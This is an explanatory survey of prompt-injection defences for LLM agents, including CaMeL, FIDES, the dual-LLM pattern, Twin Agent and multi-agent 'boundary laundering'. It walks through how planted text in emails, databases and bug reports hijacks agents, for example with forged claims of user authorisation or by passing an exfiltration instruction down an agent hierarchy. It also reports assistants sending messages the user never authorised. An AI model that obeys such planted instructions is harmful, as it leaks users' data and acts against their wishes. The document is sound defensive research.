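Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, combined 13 published defences into 65 stacks of one to four and ran them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Without any defence, the agent completed 80.0% of ordinary tasks and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. One stack of four defences reduced attack success to zero, but the agent then completed only 5.0% of ordinary tasks. The stack was secure mainly because the agent had almost stopped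 working; in the runs with attacks, it never called a tool that could change anything.

The researchers attributed 30 of this stack's 38 failed tasks to interactions between the defences, each of which worked as designed. The first defence marked untrusted text, the next two removed suspicious or command-like text, and the fourth compared proposed tool calls with the user's task. The markers could trigger unnecessary removals or corrupt a file's identifier, and the removals could delete evidence that the fourth defence needed to approve a call. Repairing the handoffs between defences raised task completion to 35.0%, and attack success stayed at zero.

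A lighter stack that marked the boundaries of untrusted content and restricted the tools available for each task did far better. With it, the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. The four-defence stack looked slightly more secure against these fixed attacks, but when Chen and colleagues tailored the attacks to each stack, both let through 8.0%.

### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

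A defence's score on a fixed test set is an average over attacks written without knowledge of that defence. A real attacker can study the defence, or observe what it blocks, and then use whatever seems most likely to work in every later attempt. In the opening example, the three checks miss 5% of attacks on average, but an attacker who finds their shared blind spot and keeps exploiting it succeeds almost every time.

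*The Attacker Moves Second* supports this with tests of twelve published prompt injection defences, including prompt-based methods such as marking untrusted text, models trained to resist injection, and separate detectors. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them, according to the summary by Narisetty and colleagues.

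Short tests can make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the attacks adapt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a "sandwich" defence, which repeats the trusted instructions around the untrusted text. The model leaked protected information in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds but in 3.8% over 277 rounds, and the worst leak grew from trivial to nearly complete. The paper recommends against relying on any evaluation shorter than 50 to 100 rounds.

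It is less clear whether defences that enforce rules outside the model will fare the same way. Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have validated these "out-of-band" defences mostly on fixed benchmarks too. In June 2026, Narisetty's team tested one such defence, Progent, which uses software to check each tool call against a list of permissions. They ran it on three of AgentDojo's task groups with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and repeated the study three times.

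Progent reduced the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% without a defence to 4.2%. The adaptive attack targeted the component that writes and updates the permissions, which is the only part of the system that relies on a model. It presented the harmful action as a routine and necessary step, but succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Progent's developers had earlier reported success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks, using a stronger model.

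This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers tried only one hand-written attack template, and they suspect that the gentle wording meant for the permission-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. A low score could therefore reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. The small agent also ignored every injection in one of the three task groups even with no defence, which lowers all the averages. The defence also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. LaunchSafe, the company behind the study, builds its own products on this type of defence, although the report states these limits openly.

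The effort behind "adaptive" attacks varies widely across these studies. Chen and colleagues allowed their automated attacker up to five attempts per task, Narisetty and colleagues used one template, and the competition drew on hundreds of people competing for prize money. A success rate under adaptive attack means little unless the reader knows how long the attacker searched and what feedback each attempt gave them.

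### Can anyone solve prompt injection completely?

Broken defences don't prove that a better one is impossible. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a more general argument based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the kind of information and the authority for sharing it. The paper applies the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can then succeed by supplying a false fact that would make the action appropriate if it were true, without writing anything that looks like a command.

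One example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. An assistant that ignores all such statements will refuse genuine requests, and one that believes them all will pay fraudulent ones. Separating instructions from data doesn't help, because the statement is data that the assistant needs for the task.

Before acting, the agent has some evidence it has verified and some claims it hasn't. Suppose the evidence and claims are identical in two situations. In one, the request is genuine and the agent should act. In the other, the unverified claims come from an attacker and acting would do harm. Since the agent cannot tell the situations apart, it acts with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at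 least one of them is 50% or more.

This proof does not depend on the agent being a language model. A clerk with the same email and no way to contact the department would face the same choice. The proof also applies to a stack of checks. If three checkers read the same email and have no other evidence, they can only apply a more complicated rule to the same facts, and the stack's two error rates still add up to 1. Adding another checker could remove the dilemma only if that checker had evidence the others lacked.

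The proof assumes that the two indistinguishable situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it does not show they exist in every deployment. If the finance system records approvals, software can look up the refund and tell the two situations apart. The researchers reply that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, whereas each means of verification covers only some of them. That is plausible for an assistant that handles all of someone's correspondence, but much less so for an agent that only pays invoices from a fixed list of suppliers.

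The proof is also about fully autonomous agents, which must either act or block. A tiered system can refer the request to a person, who may know whether the approval is real, and the paper includes consulting the user among the ways to resolve the ambiguity. The theorem gives no estimate of how often the ambiguity arises. If one request in a thousand depends on a claim nobody can check, the system could refuse all of those requests and lose little.

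The paper's experiments support a narrower conclusion than its title. In one, the researchers wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the user had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two widely used injection classifiers could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the classifiers saw only the email, and whether the claim was false depended on what the user had told the assistant. The test confirms that the email alone doesn't contain enough information to judge the claim. A checker that could also see the user's request would have that information.

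In another experiment, an attacking model tried to make an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply that the user had not authorised. The attacker revised its emails over up to 15 rounds, in three parallel attempts, and succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best emails also worked unchanged on three other models, between 63.3% and 92.6% of the time. Most of the successful emails falsely said that the user had given permission, and the assistant accepted this as the user's own instruction.

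The result is serious for any agent that relies on its own reading of an email to decide who authorised what. But ordinary software could have exposed the false attribution by checking the mail server's record of what the user sent, so this is not a case of the theorem's unavoidable dilemma. The assistant was also instructed to send appropriate replies without asking the user. The reference system would have stopped at that point, because every message that leaves the organisation goes to a person first.

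Clearer limits from the user also helped. In another test, an email thread combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had said that external communication needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% and 0% respectively. These scenarios had no deliberate attacker, so they show only that some failures come from missing instructions and are easy to fix.

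### Raising the cost and limiting the harm

A defence can be worth having even if some attacks will always get through. In the competition, an attacker needed on average about 12 attempts for each success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. A low success rate helps most when defenders can see failed attempts, because each one gives them a chance to block the sender or warn other users. It helps less when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of organisations that don't share what they see.

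Several checks together can also limit the damage from attacks they fail to stop. In the tests reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, each defence that relied on the model eventually allowed a leak with a severity score of 0.9 or higher. Several of these defences combined still leaked, but the worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10. A single output filter that did not rely on the model did better, allowing no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

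The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position. In the post for the centre described earlier, David C doubts that a complete cure will come and favours safeguards outside the model. Chen and colleagues cite the centre's advice to use defences in layers. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". These views are compatible with the impossibility argument, whose proponents accept that defences are worthwhile. The remaining disagreement is over how many useful tasks depend on claims that an agent cannot check.

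Fogel, the OWASP contributor, wants defenders to put more effort into constraining an agent after an injection has succeeded. Poireault reports that he called a rule of thumb from Meta helpful. Under this rule, an agent in a session without human approval should have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Fogel added that researchers have already demonstrated attacks that need only two. He also described attacks in which a list of permitted commands made the attacker's work easier, because the commands the agent needed were already on it.

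## What can tiers enforced by code guarantee?

Fogel's advice is to constrain an agent after an injection has succeeded. A constraint can make certain actions impossible even if the model obeys every planted instruction it reads, whereas a detector has to recognise hostile text however the attacker words it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this aim into the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

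### Limits around the whole agent

The oldest constraints of this kind can be applied without knowing the agent's task. Under least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. A sandbox isolates a program to keep its commands from affecting the rest of the machine. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) combines the two in a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit there found 12 keys for outside services in one agent's start-up file, where a hijacked agent could have read them and passed them on.

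The design has four layers:

1. A sandbox intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system, so a harmful command can damage only the agent's own environment.
2. A separate program holds the keys. The agent sends its requests to that program, which adds the key and forwards them, so the agent has no key to leak.
3. Network rules let each agent connect only to a list of approved addresses.
4. Labels in the prompt mark who sent each message and which text is untrusted, and written rules tell the model not to obey the untrusted parts.

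Maiti calls the prompt layer the "most brittle" of the four because it works only if the model follows the rules. The other layers work regardless of what the model does. The sandbox adds only 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

The evidence for the design is thin. When Maiti wrote in March 2026, the agents still ran on ordinary virtual machines, and the complete design was still a migration target. To show what the design would stop, Maiti matched its layers to eleven cases from another team's red-teaming study, but did not run the attacks against it.

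Limits of this sort reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the agent can still misuse any action they allow. It cannot read its Slack key, but it can still ask the program that holds the key to post a message. A list of approved addresses has the weakness that EchoLeak exposed, since an approved service can carry stolen data too. An email assistant needs permission to send email, and no network rule can distinguish the message the user wanted from the one the attacker wanted, because both go to the same mail server. To tell them apart, the system has to track whose text led to each action.

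### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

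Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to summarize $VAR1, and the controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model's last instruction is to display $VAR2. If the email contains a command to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model receives that command, and that model has no means of deleting anything.

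The controller can make one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, software can confirm that the answer is one of them and then show it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The summary can also mislead the user.

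Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap. An attacker can change a value that one of the assistant's steps uses without changing the steps themselves. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, but text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without having seen either address.

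### How CaMeL handles a request

The same researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before the system reads any untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the tag records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

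Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with a simple example in which a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program with three steps: fetch the latest email, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send a reminder to the result. The program already contains the reminder's subject and text.
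2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy for outgoing mail, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's rules list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the user can be the one to decide.

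If the email tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards a mailbox. If the planted text makes the quarantined model return a stranger's address, the policy stops the reminder at step 4. It would also stop the reminder if Bob had changed his address, because the interpreter cannot distinguish the two cases. If the planted text names another trusted contact, the policy lets the reminder go to the wrong colleague.

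Dividing the work this way can also improve privacy. The quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine, in which case the company that hosts the privileged model never receives the emails.

### Control-flow integrity

In ordinary software security, control-flow integrity means that a program can follow only the paths that a policy permits. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) applies the term to agents whose tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A single CaMeL agent has this property, but it can fail when one CaMeL agent passes text to another as an instruction.

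This is a stronger kind of assurance than a low miss rate because the model that writes the plan never reads the attacker's text, so no wording can add a step. The assurance holds only if the interpreter works correctly, every tool call goes through it, and the user's request contains no text copied from an attacker. Even then, control-flow integrity leaves an attacker four openings.

Tiers enforced by code can still let an attacker put false content inside a permitted action. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss. The plan fixes the tool calls and the recipient, but text planted in a calendar entry can change the body of the message, so the boss receives the attacker's words from the user's account. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks whose only effect is misleading text.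 Such attacks will account for more of the harm as agents write more of what people read and act on.

Planted text can also affect which of a plan's existing branches the agent takes. If the plan is to add a calendar event when an email contains a meeting request, the email's sender decides whether the agent adds one. That is usually harmless, but in one task in the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Someone who can write a transaction's description might be able to trigger the change. A plan with branches is therefore safe only if every branch is acceptable when an attacker picks it.

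A plan's branches can also leak information. Suppose a plan opens a web page only if a private message says that a deal has closed. The site's owner can learn about the deal from the visit, even though the agent never sent the message to anyone. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general type, known as side channels, in their own system.

The last weakness is a wrong or missing policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that a CaMeL agent with no policies still has control-flow integrity, but in the example with Bob, nothing would stop the reminder from going to the attacker's address. Someone has to write and maintain a rule for each tool. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he has trouble with such rules himself. Under strict rules, users also have to review more harmless actions.

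### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL applies each policy only when the program reaches the relevant call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates security alerts and may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident team approves. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL detects the omission only when the program tries to disconnect the computer, after the agent has spent time and money on the analysis.

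CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before running it. It converts the plan into a diagram of states, where each state records which tools the agent has called and where its data came from. A model checker then searches every path through the diagram for policy violations. If it finds one, it returns the path that led to it, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the whole run, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies cannot express these rules naturally because they apply to one tool call at a time.

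CaMeLoT's check does not predict how often a loop will run, so it allows for any number of repetitions and may reject a safe plan. CaMeL's ordinary policies must still check facts that appear only during the run, such as who may read a particular document. The model checker proves only that a plan follows the rules it is given, so a plan without an approval step passes if the rule requiring approval is missing.

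### Information-flow labels

CaMeL makes its full plan before reading any data, which is awkward when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent choose one action at a time and uses labels to control it. Every piece of data has a label that records whether the data is trusted (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality).

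When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Anything derived from an untrusted email is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both. Before each tool call, software compares the labels with two rules:

- A consequential action can go ahead only if the decision to take it, and the details it uses, come from trusted data.
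- Data can go only to people who are all allowed to read it.

Designers can relax the first rule for particular details. For instance, they can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body.

These rules would stop an ordinary agent from doing most useful work. Once the agent read one email from outside, its whole conversation would become untrusted, and the software would block every consequential action after that. FIDES therefore borrows from the dual-LLM pattern, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) observes that CaMeL does too. FIDES hides a value behind a variable name whenever the value would give the conversation a stricter label, and leaves everything else visible to the planning model.

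The hidden data can still influence the plan through answers derived from it. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES stores the emails as variables and asks a quarantined model whether they contain a request, allowing only "yes" or "no" as the answer. If the planning model sees "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date and participants in a fixed format, and the planning model creates the event without seeing these details. Strictly speaking, this breaks the first rule, because one untrusted bit has reached the planning model. Costa and colleagues argue that a designer may reasonably allow this because a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. The sender can still cause the event to be created and choose its date and participants.

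Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. With the rules off, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either. The rules therefore provided the security, and the variables let the agent keep working under them. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

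| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the rules allow many travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted data, so they didn't lower the ordinary agent's performance. FIDES performed worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

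The count of zero depends partly on how the researchers labelled fields and scored attacks. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company that deploys the system has no list of the attacks it will face, so it must decide which fields an attacker could reach. Narisetty and colleagues add that in the deployed form of FIDES, data with a forgotten label counts as trusted. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successes against FIDES with the rules on, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. Across all the agents, they discounted attempts that the rules had blocked, messages that the rules allowed, and attacks that only altered text. The result therefore shows that no attack broke the rules, but attacks could still have done harm within them.

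FIDES also controls only direct movements of data. Someone who can watch the order of the agent's tool calls may still infer something about secret data from the agent's decisions. Blocking these leaks would bar the agent, after it reads anything secret, from using any tool whose effects an outsider might see. Costa and colleagues judged that too restrictive.

### How much freedom to give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They instead ask which restricted agents would still be useful and describe six design patterns.

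| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the details of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
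| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted data only by name | Change the value behind a name |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading any data, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

Unlike the others, context minimisation deals mainly with hostile text in the user's own prompt. For example, a customer might try to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount. If the chatbot first turns the request into a database query and the customer's text is then removed from its context, that text cannot affect the quote.

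The right pattern depends on what the agent has to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In an ordinary agent, instructions in one hostile file could redirect the search and make the agent send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so an attacker can at most get the hostile file emailed to accounts. They could also get a file sent there by submitting a real invoice.

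Fixing the plan in advance protects less when the tools are powerful. If an assistant commits to using only a search command and a move command, planted text could still supply the arguments to those commands, making the assistant search for sensitive files and move them to a public drive. A fixed plan is safe only if its tools are harmless with any arguments that untrusted data can supply.

The loss of usefulness also depends on the agent's task. An email assistant loses little, since an email from a stranger should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more. If it never sees the results of its query, it can neither judge whether they answer the question nor try a better query.

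### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack using OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL is meant to cover succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who relay these figures, also report that CaMeL's models processed about 2.8 times as much input text and produced about 2.7 times as much output. As with FIDES, the attacks came from a fixed set.

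CaMeL's loss in completed tasks was modest only with a strong planning model. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers measured a completion rate of only about 35% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Hu and colleagues tested that model themselves, CaMeL completed 30 of 97 tasks, while an undefended agent completed 60. Part of the gap arose because they let the privileged model retry a failed plan only three times instead of ten. No attack succeeded in their run either.

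This pattern follows from the design, because the interpreter provides the security and works the same way with any model. Usefulness depends on whether the privileged model can write a correct program for data it has never seen, so a better model should make the system more useful without changing the guarantee. Even a perfect planner will be unable to complete some tasks. For example, a programmer looking for a bug cannot list every step before seeing the first error message.

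### Cheaper designs

Several newer designs let the acting model see a little of the untrusted data. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a gateway stores sensitive data and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. For an invoice, the summary might contain the supplier, amount and due date. The agent can plan with this information but cannot use the number to recover the document.

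SecureClaw also checks each approved action before carrying it out. When the agent proposes to send the invoice, a policy engine approves one exact request, including the recipient and the version of the document. The approval contains a code computed from these details with a secret key. A separate program, the only one that can send anything, recomputes the code before acting. If the agent has changed the recipient, the codes differ and the program refuses to send the invoice. The program also rejects approvals that have expired or that the agent has already used.

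This guarantees that the action carried out is the action approved, even if an attacker controls the agent completely, but not that the approval was right. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a policy may be too coarse and allow an action involving the wrong person or document. The summaries are another weak point. Software shortens them and removes known suspicious markers, but each text field can still hold up to 512 characters, so planted instructions may reach the agent. If they do, security depends on the policy.

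Twin Agent, from July 2026, further limits what can pass between the tiers. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted data, and a Safe Agent calls the tools. Because the Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, it can send just a hint about the next step instead of summarising everything it reads. Each hint is limited to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. A detector screens each hint, and the Safe Agent gets a reminder to treat hints as information, not commands.

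The table shows how these designs did on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

| Design and model | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 of 97 | 30 of 97 | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 of 97 | 61 of 97 | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| SecureClaw, GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 97 | 59 of 97 | 31.5% | 0.6% |

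CaMeL and Twin Agent are directly comparable here because Hu and colleagues ran both on the same model. Twin Agent completed only one more task overall than the undefended agent, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. It completed fewer of the messaging tasks than the undefended agent, 66.7% against 90.5%, but more in the other three groups.

Twin Agent's advantage is clearest in programming. Hu and colleagues planted instructions in 232 bug reports and asked agents using GPT-5.2 to fix the bugs. The undefended agent fixed 61.2% and carried out the planted instruction in 97.0% of cases. A strict version of the dual-LLM pattern, in which nothing from the bug report reached the acting model, prevented every attack but fixed no bugs. Twin Agent also prevented every attack, and it fixed 62.5% of the bugs.

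Twin Agent achieves this by accepting a weaker kind of security. Its software enforces the length of a hint, but the hint is still free text that an attacker can influence, and a model reads it before acting. The design assumes that a strong model will not obey an injection that is short and looks harmless enough to pass the detector. Hu and colleagues tested this with attacks tailored to the system. The planted text took over the Explore Agent every time and made it pass on the attacker's hint. Some hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and in 11 of those 57 (4.7% of all cases), the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action. When the researchers repeated those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded again, but an attacker who can send many bug reports may need only one success.

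Hu and colleagues also varied the length limit on hints between 50 and 200 characters. Longer hints helped the Safe Agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks through. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. The researchers state that the design has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it.

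## Does securing each agent secure a hierarchy of agents?

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity only if the privileged model, which writes the plan, reads nothing but trusted text. For a single agent, that text is the user's request. In a hierarchy, most agents receive their requests from another agent instead. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee does not survive this change.

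The analysis covers a restricted kind of system in which the agents form a tree. The user talks only to the orchestrator at the top. Each agent has its own tools and can call the agents directly below it, its children, just as it calls a tool. A child has one parent and treats the parent's message as its user's request. The parent receives the child's final answer as a tool result.

An agent therefore treats answers from the agents below it as untrusted data, but treats instructions from the agent above it as trusted text. Text that goes up the tree and back down becomes trusted without anyone having checked it.

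### How untrusted data becomes an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues built an example from three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. A database agent can query a database, a notification agent can send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator directs both. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

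1. The orchestrator's privileged model writes a program with three steps: get the applicant information from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise it, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent's privileged model writes a program that makes one query. The interpreter stores the result in a variable, so the privileged model never reads the planted text.
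3. The orchestrator receives the result, also as a variable, and its quarantined model writes the summary. The planted instruction survives in the summary, which the interpreter still treats as untrusted.
4. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent receives the whole sentence as its user's request.
5. The notification agent's privileged model reads the request, including the planted instruction. It writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the data to the outside address.

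The untrusted data became a trusted instruction at step 4. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same programs as they did without the attack, and the notification agent followed the plan it had made from its request. Every agent kept its own control-flow integrity, but the system still sent the applicants' details to a stranger.

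The hijacked notification agent received the planted text in a message from its parent agent and never queried the database. In the earlier case, the verifier that obeyed an injection had opened the hostile page itself.

The three agents ran without policies on their tool calls. A policy that allowed email only to addresses in the company directory would have stopped the leak. A policy that relied on CaMeL's tags might not have, because the notification agent treated the outside address as part of its user's request, so its interpreter had no basis for tagging the address as untrusted.

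The security firm Trail of Bits had already described the general problem in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), which calls agents "confused deputies laundering malicious data from other agents". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate permissions. The firm's demonstration attacks worked even when individual agents had strong defences against injection, and even when they recognised the text as unsafe. The example with Julie extends this to agents whose defences are enforced by code.

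Claude Code's sub-agents also receive the orchestrator's instruction as a user message. Anthropic therefore has its checking model review each task when the orchestrator delegates it, while it is still recognisable as the orchestrator's choice. A second check, when the sub-agent reports back, covers cases where the task was harmless but the sub-agent read something hostile while doing it. Both checks apply at the same boundary as in the example, but they depend on a model's judgement.

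Running CaMeL in each agent does stop attacks that must change the plan of the agent that reads the hostile data. In *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), planted text in public data makes a database agent query a private database. With CaMeL, the database agent's privileged model never reads that text, so it cannot add the query to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with CaMeL in every agent. The attack failed in all five trials, and the system still answered every harmless query correctly. Five trials is a small sample, but the result is expected from CaMeL's design.

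### Why individual guarantees do not compose

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that a hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if each agent has control-flow integrity individually.

The proof depends on an expressivity assumption about what the agents can do. It has two parts:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
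- For any agent and any two of its tools, some request makes the agent call the first tool and then call the second with details that depend on the first result. Either tool may be a child agent, and the two may be the same.

The system is a tree of at least two agents, so an agent whose tool returns untrusted data, such as one that reads email, must have a parent or a child.

If the email agent has a child, then by the second part of the assumption, some request makes it read a message and then instruct the child based on the message's contents. For example, the user might ask it to read the latest email and have the calendar agent arrange whatever the email proposes. The child's plan then depends on the text of the email.

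If the email agent has a parent, some request will make the parent ask it for the text of a message and then call it again with an instruction based on that text. For example, the user might ask the orchestrator to find a client's latest email and then have the email agent look up whatever the email mentions. The email agent's plan is safe on the first call, but on the second call its request includes the client's text. In the example with Julie, the text passed from one child to another, but the proof has to use the same child twice because some hierarchies have only one.

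Peters-Gill and colleagues call the assumption mild, and it is mild for agents that write their own plans and exchange free text. An orchestrator that could not pass one agent's findings to another would be of little use. The proof would also hold under a much weaker assumption. It requires only that one agent can build an instruction for another from untrusted content, while the paper assumes that every agent can do this for every pair of tools.

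The assumption can fail in simpler systems. A fixed pipeline might send each child the same instruction every time, or a parent might only be able to choose from requests that a programmer wrote in advance. A parent that can fill in only a date is a borderline case, because the child's plan then technically depends on untrusted data, but a date has no room for a planted instruction.

The theorem establishes that some request breaks the guarantee, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. The attacker doesn't choose what the user asks for, and the child's model may ignore planted text that it reads. A hierarchy of separately secured agents loses the assurance that no wording of the planted text can add an action. Where untrusted text reaches a child's instructions, security depends again on how well the child's model resists it.

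### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, changes how a parent calls a child. In the ordinary arrangement, the parent sends one piece of text. In multi-CaMeL, it sends two things:

- The message is the instruction, written in plain language. The child's privileged model reads it.
- The variables are named values, such as a recipient or a document. The child's privileged model knows them only by name, and its program fetches them while it runs.

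In the example with Julie, the orchestrator would ask the notification agent to send the provided summary to Julie on Slack, and would pass the summary itself as a variable. The notification agent's privileged model would write a program that fetches the summary and sends it. The planted instruction could still appear in Julie's Slack message, but it could not make the agent send an email as well.

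The orchestrator's prompt tells it to put anything that came from a tool into the variables, and the interpreter enforces the separation with two rules. First, the message may not depend on any tool output. This rule alone is enough for control-flow integrity. Second, a value keeps its tags when it moves between agents, so a policy in the notification agent can use the fact that the summary came from the database.

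Under the first rule, the whole system has a single plan. It starts with the orchestrator's program. Each call to a child expands into the program that the child writes, and that program depends only on the message. Repeating this expansion down the tree gives a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. The theorem no longer applies, because both cases of its proof assume that the child's planner reads whatever the parent passes to it.

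Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's branches runs, as it can with a single CaMeL agent. In a hierarchy, the branch can determine which of several prepared messages a child agent receives.

The current interpreter may also miss some dependencies. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a critique of CaMeL in which Garby and colleagues found that a variable can keep a trusted label even when its value depends on an untrusted condition. Suppose a program sets a value to "routine" and changes it to "urgent" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the program never runs the line that makes the change, and the interpreter may treat "routine" as trusted even though the email determined it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so a mislabeled value could end up in a message. An attacker could normally only choose between values that the planner had written, but the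 software still does not fully match the proof.

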